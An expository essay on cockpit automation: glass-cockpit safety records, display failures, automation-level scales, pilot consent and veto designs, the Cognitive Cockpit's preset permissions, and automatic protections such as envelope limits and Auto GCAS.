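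By then the Airbus A320 had gone further. In *Safety at a Glance*, Young (2025) calls it the first airliner with a full glass cockpit, meaning one built around screens, and with digital fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Airlines still had doubts about such cockpits. According to a 1999 report cited by Young, Continental Airlines had wondered when it acquired the Boeing 757 whether the average pilot could manage the automation and whether it would lead to large errors. In the report, under 1 per cent of pilots converting to screens for the first time failed, about the same rate as for traditional aircraft.

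The new cockpits also removed the flight engineer, who might have noticed a fault. An engine display with automatic alerts took over much of the engineer's work, and airlines wanted to fly even large aircraft with two pilots. Pilots' unions fiercely opposed this. According to *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a presidential task force said in 1981 that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 might be even safer than existing aircraft. The task force cited greater redundancy and reliability, and the better information that digital equipment and screens would give the crew.

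Ten years after that forecast, Billings reported that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen while highly automated two-pilot aircraft were in service. He also described a sharp fall in collisions with terrain after ground-proximity warnings arrived in 1975, so the overall rates don't show how much the screens contributed.

The problem that did appear resembled the one McDaniel described. After a few years on the 757 and 767, pilots complained of having too much to do, although researchers had feared that automation would leave them with too little. The main cause was the keyboard and small screen they used to instruct the flight management system, which required a particular sequence and code for each entry. Sometimes both pilots became absorbed in the task and neither looked out of the window. Airlines gradually began to teach crews to leave the system alone below 10,000 feet and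 fly by hand. NASA and Boeing engineers admitted that they had underestimated how eagerly pilots would try to use the system.

### When a screen goes dark

Airliner designers assume that screens will fail. According to Young's summary of the FAA's guidelines, a surge in the electrical supply must not blank the screens, a spilled drink must not create a hazard, and other equipment must not interfere with the picture. Pilots must be able to read the screens in different lighting conditions. No single failure may blank all of them, and the aircraft needs backups such as standby flight instruments.

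Suppose that the captain's attitude display fails in cloud. In a typical airliner, the safeguards work in this order:

1. Separate wiring and computers keep the fault from spreading to the other screens.
2. The crew, or the system itself, moves the lost picture to a neighbouring screen. This is called reversion. The neighbouring screen must then drop or shrink whatever it was showing.
3. The captain compares the picture with the co-pilot's, which normally comes from different sensors.
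4. If the two disagree, both pilots look at the standby instrument, which has its own source of information and can settle the matter.

The last step uses the same logic as the Space Shuttle's voting computers, with the standby instrument as the third vote. The standby must be independent, or a single fault could corrupt two of the three readings, which would then outvote the correct one. On the 757 and 767, Boeing kept some of the old electromechanical instruments to back up the flight-critical information on the screens.

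Standby instruments cover only a few quantities, such as attitude, airspeed and altitude. There is no standby for a page of hydraulic readings. *The Future Flight Deck*, a 1995 paper by Britain's Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators and the Royal Aeronautical Society, reviewed in 2005, warned that emergency checklists on a screen might not help the crew, because the screen could fail or the amount and order of the information could confuse them. The paper called for attitude, speed, height and heading to be in view at all times.

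The pilots also argued that designers had developed the new instruments without coordination or enough feedback from users. According to a review reprinted with the paper, moving tapes showed speed less clearly than a needle on a round dial. The review cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 184 incidents that crews had reported confidentially. About three-quarters of the automation incidents involved vertical navigation displays, while few involved the maps. Airlines therefore had some reason to accept the map, which was obviously easier to read, and to keep the old format where a new one had no such clear advantage.

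### Light aircraft changed first and measured later

Light aircraft went through the same change much faster. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a study for the AOPA Air Safety Institute first released in 2012, Kenny (2020) records that in 2002 Cirrus became the first major manufacturer to deliver aircraft with screens. By 2006, more than 98 per cent of new aircraft of the models in the study had them. Most of the guidance came during the change or after it. A timeline from GAMA (2012), the manufacturers' association, shows that it issued recommended practices for integrated cockpits in 2004 and asked the FAA to update its training handbooks in 2005, and that the FAA's handbook on advanced avionics appeared in 2009.

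The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, then tested the assumption that screens would make these aircraft safer. Its 2010 study, *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft*, compared single-engine piston aircraft with screens to those with dials, all built between 2002 and 2006. Investigators counted accidents from 2002 to 2008 and used an FAA survey of flying activity to calculate accident rates per flight hour for 2006 and 2007.

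The table combines fleet sizes from the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement*, accident counts from Max Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, and hourly rates from the magazine *Plane & Pilot*.

| | Screens | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
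| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

Aircraft with and without screens had almost identical overall accident rates, but the fatal accident rate was 2.4 times as high with screens. The Flight Safety Foundation repeats the investigators' warning that the fatal rates are based on small numbers and have a large standard error. Aircraft with screens also had higher rates of both accidents and fatal accidents in cloud and at night, when screens might have been expected to help most.

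The two groups did different kinds of flying. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the FAA about the study, the NTSB explained that flying schools made more use of aircraft with dials. Those aircraft had more accidents during take-off and landing, when low speeds make an impact easier to survive. Aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. Their pilots were also more experienced and more likely to hold an instrument rating, which should have made them safer. The NTSB concluded only that screens had brought no significant improvement in safety.

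Kenny found a further problem. The change to screens coincided with the arrival of new, faster designs from Cirrus and Columbia, nearly all of which had screens, and he argued that the NTSB had not accounted for this. His own study covered 20,767 piston aircraft built between 1996 and 2010. These are its US accidents from 2001 to 2010, divided by design; the older designs are those of Cessna, Piper, Beechcraft and Mooney:

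| | Dials: accidents | Dials: fatal | Screens: accidents | Screens: fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older designs | 489 | 91 (19%) | 116 | 16 (14%) |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 17 | 6 (35%) | 104 | 43 (41%) |
| Total | 506 | 97 (19%) | 220 | 59 (27%) |

The mix of aircraft designs accounts for nearly all of the considerably higher overall share of accidents that were fatal in aircraft with screens. If each design's accidents had been fatal as often with screens as with dials, we would expect about 58 fatal accidents in aircraft with screens, and there were 59. However, the dial percentage for Cirrus and Columbia aircraft is based on only 17 accidents.

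Within each class of aircraft, Kenny found little difference between those with screens and those with dials. Among older designs, aircraft with screens had lower rates of fatal accidents, but in every class they had more accidents during take-offs, landings and abandoned landings. He had no figures for the hours each model flew, so he counted years in service, which gave a busy training aircraft the same weight as one that rarely flew. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, added that nobody knows how many pilots have used a screen to escape from cloud they should not have entered. Kenny's comparison is the better guide to whether the screens themselves were dangerous, and it gives little sign that they were. It also doesn't show the general gain in safety that the NTSB had set out to test for.

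A single fault can remove more information from an electronic display than from dials, as one NTSB case shows. In April 2007, near Luna, New Mexico, a blockage formed in a light aircraft's pitot tube, which faces the oncoming air and supplies the pressure that instruments use to calculate airspeed. With dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed indicator. The electronic display removed airspeed, altitude and rate of climb together, and the pilot learned only that the air data computer had failed, not why or whether the fault could be fixed in flight.

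Most pilots of new light aircraft had been flying with screens for years when the NTSB asked the FAA to require manuals to explain such failures, to add questions about screens to pilots' written tests, and to set training for particular equipment. The NTSB also wanted mechanics to report more faults voluntarily, because the rules did not require reports of some malfunctions its investigators had found.

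### Checking a reading and checking advice

The record indicates that multifunction displays were adopted cautiously in airliners, but the concerns differed from those about decision aids. People doubted whether expert systems would give correct advice, while Boeing and the airlines asked whether screens would be affordable, readable in sunlight and easy to learn. Trials and standby instruments resolved enough of these concerns for screens to become normal in new airliners during the 1980s. In light aircraft, screens were adopted with little caution of either kind.

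The main reason for treating the two differently is that a crew can often check a reading without understanding the machine that produced it. If the captain's screen shows 20,000 feet while the co-pilot's screen and the standby altimeter both show 17,000, the captain knows which to doubt. When the decision aid ranks airport B first, the captain has no standby ranking to compare it with. The captain can ask for a newer cloud report and look up the runway's length, but no instrument measures whether the aid gave the runway too much weight. A second aid with different rules might rank C first, but that would not show that either aid was broken, because two competent captains might also disagree.

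This contrast has exceptions on both sides. A pilot can check some advice, such as an equal-time point, by hand. Some displays are hard to check, such as a map that shows a computer's estimate of the aircraft's position over data that somebody typed in on the ground. The Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators wrote that regulators often would not let crews fly an approach on the flight management system alone, largely because of errors in its database. The regulators wanted radio beacons on the ground to correct the system. The Guild objected that the ban applied even where crews could check the map against good beacons.

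A cross-check also works only if somebody looks at the instruments. Lee described a Boeing 747 that lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes. The instruments showed the loss accurately the whole time, but nobody in the crew noticed.

Concurrence also depends on the displays. A captain deciding whether to accept the route to B will read the weather, the fuel and the state of the remaining engine from screens, and some of that information may come from the same computer that produced the ranking. If the cloud report in that computer is wrong, the recommendation and the page the captain uses to check it will both be wrong in the same way. The captain can catch the error only by using a source independent of that computer, such as a radio call to the airport.

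## How is the pilot's agreement built into the cockpit?

A captain who has checked the weather at B by radio still needs a way to direct the aircraft there, usually a button or a short keyboard entry. Designers must decide what the screen shows beside it, how much one press authorizes, and what happens if nobody presses it. Engineers have sorted the possible designs into numbered scales since the late 1970s, and some are now routine in airliners.

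### Two scales of automation

The best-known scale comes from work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share the remote control of a vehicle's arms and sensors. Researchers now usually give their ten levels in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
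| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

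At level 5 the computer needs the person's concurrence before it acts, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action. Above level 6 the computer acts without waiting for the person, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards.

McDaniel, who cited the scale from a 1979 article by Sheridan, thought it too narrow for a fighter cockpit because it dealt only with decisions. Somebody or something must also perceive the situation, predict how it will develop, carry out the action and monitor the result. He wanted designers to divide a function into such parts and give each one to the pilot or the machine. His own scale runs from 0 to 10, and the last column here follows from his definitions:

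| Level | Name | How it works | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The pilot controls the function continuously | Nothing controls it |
| 1 | Operator amplification | The system enhances the pilot's inputs | There is no input to enhance |
| 2 | Operator aiding | The system provides processed information or suggestions | Nothing changes |
| 3 | Reprogrammable | The pilot can halt the function, modify it and restart it | It carries on |
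| 4 | Informed | The function needs data from the pilot | It stops and waits |
| 5 | Optional path | The function needs the pilot to choose from a list | It stops and waits |
| 6 | Consent | The function shows its next action and needs a "GO" | It stops and waits |
| 7 | Optional consent | The function shows its next action and delays it for a fixed time | It acts when the time runs out |
| 8 | Adjustable | The pilot can change settings without interrupting the function | It carries on |
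| 9 | Monitored | The pilot can watch, stop and restart the function but not change it | It carries on |
| 10 | Total | The function needs neither monitoring nor a response | It carries on |

McDaniel wrote that higher levels give the machine more authority and demand less effort from the pilot. But the last column does not follow that order. A level 3 function continues if the pilot ignores it, while functions at levels 4 to 6 stop. Level 3 presumably ranks lower because the pilot can rewrite the whole sequence. The two scales also number their levels differently. Level 6 is a veto in Sheridan and Verplank's scale and concurrence in McDaniel's, so engineers given only a level number could build the wrong machine.

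### The diversion at levels 5, 6 and 7

McDaniel's three middle levels would handle the engine failure over the sea as follows:

| | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows | Airports A, B and C, with a prompt to choose | The route to B, with a prompt for "GO" | The route to B, with a countdown from 30 seconds |
| To go to B, the pilot | Selects B | Presses "GO" | Does nothing |
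| To go to C, the pilot | Selects C | Leaves the prompt alone and enters C separately | Cancels, then enters C separately |
| If the pilot does nothing | The aircraft keeps to its old route | The aircraft keeps to its old route | The aircraft turns towards B |

At levels 5 and 6, the automation waits for the pilot, but only level 5 makes routes B and C equally easy to choose. At level 6, a captain who prefers C must build that route while dealing with a failed engine. This extra work biases the captain towards the machine's first choice, even though the captain is free to refuse it. The bias is stronger at level 7 because agreeing takes no effort.

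The length of the countdown determines how much a veto is worth. McDaniel gave no figure, but a simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose that a pilot busy with the engine checklist looks at the screen once every *T* seconds and needs *r* seconds to read the message and decide. If the countdown lasts *d* seconds and may begin at any moment between two glances, the chance that the pilot can decide in time is

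*p* = (*d* − *r*) / *T*

as long as *d* − *r* lies between zero and *T*. With one glance a minute, ten seconds to decide and a 30-second countdown, the chance is one in three. To be sure of a decision in time, the designer would need a 70-second countdown, during which an aircraft flying at 400 knots covers nearly eight nautical miles. If the turn can wait that long, it can probably wait for a "GO".

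CAMA, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, was a German decision aid for military transport aircraft that let the crew modify a proposed route as well as accept or reject it. It calculated a route within seconds, and a captain who liked most of it could change one part without starting again. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) reports simulator trials in which ten German Air Force transport pilots each flew a mission three times. The missions included hostile missile sites that changed during the flight and an order to go to a new destination. The pilots liked working with CAMA and said that it increased flight safety and made missions more efficient, but their ratings don't show whether they would have rejected a bad route.

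### McDaniel's sixteen rules

A "GO" button is useful only if the pilot can see what it will do and can take control back afterwards. McDaniel's rules cover these surrounding conditions. Grouped by purpose, with his numbering, they are:

| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Override | The pilot can override, disable or disconnect automated functions (1). Any manual override is always available, and takes a single action if the function is critical (12). |
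| Visible status | The pilot can find out the state of any function (2). Every input gets a response that the pilot can observe (4). The display shows when a function is in manual mode (8). It shows only relevant information (9) and marks doubtful information (10). It also shows how many backups still work (13) and how much time remains before a delayed action (14). |
| Consistency | All automated functions follow the same pattern of operation, feedback and override (7). |
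| Weapons | The pilot gives informed consent before weapons fire (3). |
| Safe failure | A failed function does not endanger the aircraft or needlessly degrade other functions (5). Critical functions have a manual backup, redundant automation or both (11). After an override (15) or a failure (16), the function holds a safe or neutral state until the pilot takes control, and after a failure it also prompts the pilot to do so. |
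| Incapacitated pilot | The system queries the pilot, and gets no response, before it takes over (6). |

Seven of the sixteen rules concern what the pilot can see. McDaniel illustrated the danger of inadequate cockpit information with the crash of a B-1A bomber. The system that moved fuel to keep the aircraft balanced was in manual mode, which put the pilot in charge of moving the fuel. He had forgotten this, and the cockpit did not remind him adequately. When the wings swung forward, the centre of gravity was too far back. Automatic stabilisation hid the worsening handling until it was too late to recover, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another.

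The rules on safe failure also apply to a veto. Suppose the captain cancels the turn towards B with two seconds left on the countdown. Under rule 15, the autopilot should hold a safe state, such as level flight on the old course, until the captain makes an input. It must not simply give up control of the aircraft. The same rule applies if the captain cancels two seconds late, after the turn has begun, although this is an override rather than a veto.

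An override can itself be dangerous. McDaniel described an unnamed aircraft whose manual backup was so hard to operate that crews had lost aircraft while practising with it. The switch was also unreliable and sometimes engaged only part of the backup. He concluded that this aircraft would have been safer without a manual backup.

Rule 3, on weapons, excludes level 7 and everything above it, because a countdown that ends in firing does not need consent. The pilot must consent "to enable an otherwise automated process", and that process could be the release of a single bomb or attacks on several targets in turn. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* sets a stricter condition in a proposal for uncrewed wingmen that would fly alongside crewed fighters. Human flight leads would let them fly and manoeuvre with varying independence but would keep enough control to "verify and consent to any weapons employment".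 "Any" suggests a separate consent for each use, and "verify" means the pilot must check the target before agreeing. A flight lead too far away to see the target would have to check it largely from data the wingman transmits.

### Consent in an airliner

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising equipment that works without prompting. Billings distinguished three ways of managing it:

- **Management by delegation.** The pilot gives the automation a specific instruction, such as a heading or an altitude, and it carries out that instruction.
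- **Management by consent.** The pilot gives the automation its goals. It then works towards them alone, but it needs consent before each new phase of flight or before certain critical procedures.
- **Management by exception.** The automation does everything that the flight requires unless the pilot objects.

A captain who sets a heading on the autopilot is delegating. If the flight management system follows the whole route but waits for permission to descend, the captain is managing by consent. If it starts the descent unless someone intervenes, the captain is managing by exception. Management by exception resembles a veto but may protect the pilot less, because Billings's definition does not require the automation to announce each action or delay it.

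The Airbus A320 was the first aircraft Billings knew of that used management by consent. Its flight management system would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it. If the pilot enables it late, the aircraft has to descend more steeply. An airliner needs roughly three nautical miles to lose each 1,000 feet, so a descent from 20,000 feet should start about 60 miles out. A crew that enables it two minutes late, at 400 knots, has less than 47 miles left and must descend nearly 30 per cent more steeply. The crew can usually manage the steeper descent and can anticipate it.

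Billings thought that consent would matter more once "smart" decision aids arrived, because they would need close monitoring for a long time. Requiring consent was one way to provide that monitoring and to limit the aids' influence. It also kept pilots aware of what the automation was about to do.

He also stretched the idea further than is useful by suggesting that even a yaw damper, an automatic device that stops the tail from swinging, could count as working by consent, since pilots of older aircraft could switch it off. But a switch like that is only an override. If an override amounted to consent, pilots would be consenting to nearly everything their aircraft did, including things they had never thought about.

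### Route changes and clearances

Flight management systems have made one kind of agreement routine. When the crew want to change the route, for example to divert to B, they normally go through these steps:

1. A pilot enters the new destination or waypoint. The computer makes a provisional copy of the route with the change in it and leaves the active route alone.
2. The map shows the active route as a solid line and the provisional one as a dashed line.
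3. The pilots check the provisional route, ideally with one pilot entering the change and the other verifying it.
4. A pilot activates the new route with a separate action, or erases it. Boeing airliners have a key marked EXEC for this. On Airbus aircraft the provisional route is a "temporary" flight plan, which the pilot inserts.
5. If the autopilot is following the flight management system, it now steers along the new route.

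If nobody takes the fourth step, the aircraft stays on the old route. In McDaniel's terms this is consent automation, even though the pilot has usually supplied the idea and the computer has only worked out the details. Who supplied the idea affects what the pilot needs to check. A captain who typed in B is looking mainly for a typing error or a wrong waypoint, but if a decision aid chose B, the captain must also ask whether B is the right airport.

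The provisional step works only if crews use it. Billings found reprogramming so cumbersome that pilots often changed course by switching to a simpler autopilot setting. This saved time but could lose some of the protection that the fully automated mode provided. Adding more confirmation screens may therefore push pilots towards the simpler setting, which has no such screens.

Air traffic controllers can also send a clearance, or permission to fly a certain route or altitude, as text over a data link. The crew can answer WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE, or STANDBY, which requests more time without accepting the clearance. If they do not answer, they have not accepted the clearance, and the controller must reach them another way, usually by voice.

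Replying WILCO commits the crew to a clearance but does not change the aircraft's course. On many airliners the crew can load the clearance directly into the flight management system, where it appears as a provisional route until they activate it. The crew then has to agree to the diversion twice, once by replying to the controller and once by activating the route. The sensible order is to load the route, inspect it, answer the controller and then activate it, because a crew that answers first may find they have accepted a route they don't have enough fuel to fly.

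Loading also removes some work that used to serve as a check. A pilot who types six waypoints may make a mistake but has at least read all six. If the computer loads them, the pilot can activate the route without reading any. In 1991, Billings warned more broadly that data links and other advances could leave pilots less involved in the flight unless designers gave the matter more thought.

### Permissions set before take-off

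Fighter pilots may have too little time even for a "GO" button. A British project of the late 1990s, the Cognitive Cockpit, moved much of the agreement to the planning room. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, described the scheme at a NATO symposium in 2002. Before a flight, the pilot assigned each task to one of six levels:

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
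|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Performs the task |
| 1 | At call | Advise if asked | Asks for advice if needed |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise | Accepts or ignores the advice |
| 3 | In support | Advise, and act if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Announce an action and carry it out | Revokes the action if necessary |
| 5 | Automatic | Act | Interrupts if necessary |

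Level 3 requires the pilot's concurrence, and level 4 gives the pilot a veto. The project called the settings contracts because they bound the computer to limits that the pilot had accepted. Some contracts let the level change during flight. The release of chaff, strips that confuse enemy radar, might start at level 5 and drop to level 4 when less than 30 per cent remained. The computer would release chaff without asking until that point, and afterwards would announce each release so that the pilot could cancel it. Pilots could also change levels in flight by voice, by touchscreen or with switches on the throttle and stick.

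These contracts offered a new approach to the "safety net", a system researchers had been considering since the late 1980s that would take control from a pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented. Operators had accepted the idea only guardedly. Taylor and colleagues recalled that operators had concerns about its reliability and tactical usefulness, and that the need to override the pilot's authority had "proved hard to sell". With a contract, the computer could take over under conditions the pilot had approved on the ground. It would still be acting on the pilot's authority, as an autopilot does when it holds a selected altitude, though the pilot would be approving a much less predictable set of events.

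The same paper describes an imagined diversion. A missile explodes near a fighter on its way home, and the aircraft loses fuel and cabin pressure. The computer works out two routes to a diversion airfield, recommends one, and suggests dropping the external fuel tanks. Rerouting is at level 2, so the computer can only advise. The pilot asks for more information by voice and accepts the recommended route, but he ignores the suggestion about the tanks and does not begin the climb the route requires. The tanks stay on the aircraft, and both tasks stay on the computer's list.

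The computer then detects that the pilot's gaze is fixed on the route display, estimates that he is under stress, and registers a loss of altitude. Under rules that he accepted during planning, it changes several levels:

| Function | Old level | New level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | 1 | 2 |
| Ground collision avoidance | 2 | 3 |
| Electronic countermeasures | 3 | 4 |
| Flares | 3 | 4 |
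| Missile avoidance manoeuvres | 3 | 2 |

The last function moves the other way because the aircraft is short of fuel. The computer also prompts the pilot to check his altitude. He checks it and starts the climb.

Moving flares from level 3 to level 4 means that the computer releases them if the pilot does not answer, instead of withholding them. It makes this change when it estimates that he is less able to answer. This is the purpose of the scheme but also its weakness: if he is silent because he has decided to save his flares, the computer will use some of them against his wishes. Taylor and colleagues expected measurements of the pilot to give only weak signs of disorientation he was unaware of, so the computer would have to rely more on the aircraft's movements. As a safeguard, a screen lists the changed levels so that the pilot can question or override them.

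McDaniel's sixth rule suggests how an airliner could wait for the pilots' agreement but still act if they were unable to give it. The aid could wait indefinitely for a "GO", but after several minutes without any input it could prompt the pilots to confirm that they were conscious. If they didn't respond, the aircraft would turn towards B. If they were conscious but undecided, they could press a button and the aircraft would keep waiting.

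CAMA responded to what pilots did as well as what they said. When a pilot departed from the plan, the software classified the departure as an error or a deliberate change. If it was an error, the software warned the pilot and proposed a correction. If it was deliberate, the software revised its plan to fit. The pilot did not have to answer a prompt, but the method relied on the software to distinguish errors from deliberate changes.

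The evidence for the British scheme is thin. A test pilot flew the missile attack and the diversion repeatedly in a demonstration, but Taylor and colleagues added the disorientation to the scenario afterwards and worked through it on paper. Adams (2005), in *Empathetic Avionics*, reported that six pilots each flew six missions in the simulator, with the computer taking on more work as their mental workload rose. Blair Dickson, one of the researchers, thought the computer's help had improved the pilots' chances of survival but said more trials were needed to confirm it.

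The simulator could also automate the master arm switch, which must be on before weapons will release. This did not break McDaniel's rule on weapons, because arming the weapons does not fire them. But it removed one of the deliberate actions that normally come before a shot, which makes the trigger a more important safeguard.

A US Navy laboratory was testing similar aids at the time, but required the pilot to approve every one, including the release of chaff. Adams reported that, in early results, pilots hit far more targets with the aids than without them. The experiment was unfinished and did not compare approval in the moment with permission given before the flight, so it could not show which was better.

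A pilot who considers a rule on the ground has time to think and can discuss it with others, but has to imagine the situations in which it will apply. The pilot can see the situation once in the air, but may have only seconds to decide while alarms are sounding. As with the Pilot's Associate, prior permission suits tasks whose conditions a computer can measure, such as the amount of chaff left, but it suits the choice between A, B and C less well. Before take-off, the captain could approve a rule that the aid should always prefer the longest runway, but could not know about the 40-minute-old weather report.

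### How much one agreement covers

Neither McDaniel nor Billings set a test for when consent is informed. Billings said only that consent had to be informed, and that designers needed more research to keep it from becoming perfunctory. At a minimum, the screen would show the action and its main consequences before the pilot agrees. The Cognitive Cockpit let the pilot ask for more details. In the imagined diversion, he asks about the cabin pressure and learns that the failure limits him to 20,000 feet. But he explicitly accepts the route before asking for its heading and altitude, although those details are available.

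To prevent this, a designer could put the doubtful fact next to the button. If the prompt for B includes the words "weather report 40 minutes old", the captain does not have to look for the weakest part of the recommendation. This may work better than locking the button until the pilot has opened every page, because a pilot in a hurry would page through without reading.

Designers must also decide how many actions to put behind one button. A diversion to B involves a turn, a new speed, a descent and a message to the controller. One "GO" for all of them is quick, but a captain who wants the turn and not the descent can't say so. Separate prompts solve that problem and add to the work. The Cognitive Cockpit could group tasks or set them individually. In the missile attack, a single plan had five parts at different levels:

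| Part of the plan | Level | If the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start jamming the enemy radar | 3 | No jamming |
| Turn side-on to the radar | 2 | No turn |
| Release chaff | 5, then 4 | Chaff released |
| Launch a decoy | 3 | No decoy |
| Stop jamming | 5 | Jamming stops |

A reasonable way to divide a bundle of actions is to separate those the crew cannot undo. If the captain changes his mind a minute after the aircraft turns towards B, it can turn back, but the crew cannot recover dropped fuel tanks. Billings noted that when Douglas automated the MD-11 airliner's systems, it did not fully automate any task that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

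He thought that some of the pilots' own actions might need confirmation too. In two cases, pilots had shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engined airliner shortly after take-off, believing they were operating the electronic engine controls. A confirmation prompt would reverse the usual roles, since the pilot would propose the action and the machine would delay it until the pilot confirmed.

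Every prompt tries the crew's patience a little. Billings warned that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to prove that they are still there, and find ways around them. He wanted any task that kept pilots involved to be relevant to the flight, and the pilots to see its relevance. A request to approve the descent into B would meet that standard, unlike a request to press a button every ten minutes on the way there.

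## When does the aircraft act without asking?

Asking for agreement takes time, and some emergencies do not leave enough of it. Before agreeing to an action, a pilot must notice the prompt, understand it, decide and press the button. If those steps take *n*, *u*, *d* and *a* seconds, and the action will be too late after *T* seconds, concurrence is possible only when

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*

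Based on McDaniel's estimates, the left side is roughly one second for a pilot who is watching the function and several seconds for one who is not. In the diversion over the sea, *T* is several minutes, so the crew can finish a checklist first. In a fighter diving at the ground, *T* may be two seconds, which is enough for a pilot who is already watching the dive and so hardly needs a prompt.

The time pilots take to notice a problem is the hardest to plan for, because it has no upper limit. McDaniel cited an L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its whole crew dealt with a faulty warning light. Pilots can also fail to understand what is happening. In 1985 an engine on a Boeing 747 lost thrust high above the Pacific, and the aircraft rolled over and dropped 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. They had disregarded their instruments and alarms, which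 they thought were faulty.

Several kinds of automation act without waiting for the pilot's answer. Some airliners block commands that would stall or overload them, some fighters pull themselves out of a dive, and some light aircraft can land themselves. Airliners also carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

### Limits on what the pilot can command

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In a fly-by-wire airliner, flight envelope protection means the computers can resist a command that would take the aircraft outside that range, without asking the pilot first. A pilot pulling up hard to avoid a mountain could stall within seconds and has no attention to spare for a prompt.

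Airbus has used firm limits since the A320. Boeing chose limits that a pilot can override with enough force on the controls for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner.

| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep bank | The aircraft will not bank beyond 67° | Beyond 35° the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold the bank |
| Approaching a stall | The nose stops rising relative to the airflow, even with the stick fully back | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can keep pulling |
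| Heavy load on the wings | Stops at 2.5 g with the flaps up | No equivalent limit |
| Way past the limits | Switching off the units that feed or run the protection | Using more force, or a switch that disconnects the main flight computers |

The 67-degree figure is related to the load limit. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings must carry 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, and this factor reaches 2.5 between 66 and 67 degrees.

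Airbus's approach lets a pilot who sees a mountain ahead pull the stick all the way back at once, without having to feel for the edge of the stall. The argument for Boeing's approach is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may have to damage the aircraft to save it. The 747 that fell over the Pacific seems to support this. Its crew recovered with loads of about 5 g, twice what the design allowed for in service, and landed the bent aircraft with everyone alive. If a computer had held it to 2.5 g, the aircraft would have needed much more height to pull out. But bank protection might have stopped the 747 from rolling over in the first place, so the example supports both approaches.

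Firm limits also depend on the sensors. In November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes, which measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, froze in position. Because the frozen vanes gave matching readings, the computers accepted them and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, but they needed help from engineers on the ground to remove the protection, which they did by switching off an air data unit. A month later, European regulators issued an emergency directive that gave all crews of the type a procedure for such a failure.

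### Pulling up before the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin developed with the US Air Force and NASA, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS*, software compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot does not have to act, but can override the manoeuvre. Air Force statistics on the page show that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths and 26 per cent of aircraft losses.

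A fixed minimum height would be a poor trigger. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that earlier systems relied on altitude, while Auto GCAS continually calculates the time to impact. A simplified calculation shows why the difference matters. An aircraft diving at speed *V* and angle γ, which takes *t* seconds to roll level and then pulls *k* times the force of gravity *g*, loses a height of roughly

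*h* = *V t* sin γ + *V*²(1 − cos γ) / ((*k* − 1)*g*)

At 480 knots, with one second to roll and a 5 g pull, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Further height lost in a two-second wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 220 feet | 280 feet |
| 30° | 1,090 feet | 810 feet |
| 60° | 3,250 feet | 1,400 feet |

A trigger fixed at 1,000 feet would interrupt a safe, shallow low pass and come far too late in a steep dive. The last column shows how much higher the system would have to prompt the pilot if it waited two seconds for a "GO". At that height, many pilots would still be about to pull out by themselves.

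Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so unwanted interventions would be a serious nuisance and could spoil an attack. One design requirement, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, is that the system activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Acting at the last moment helps meet this requirement because the system never interferes with a pilot who starts to recover in good time. A pilot who has done nothing by that point is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. A few unwanted interventions are still possible because an alert F-16 pilot can pull harder than 5 g and might have recovered from slightly lower.

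The margin for error is thin. In the 10-degree dive, if the map showed a ridge 100 feet too low, the error would use up nearly half of the recovery height. The system also needs accurate data on the aircraft's position.

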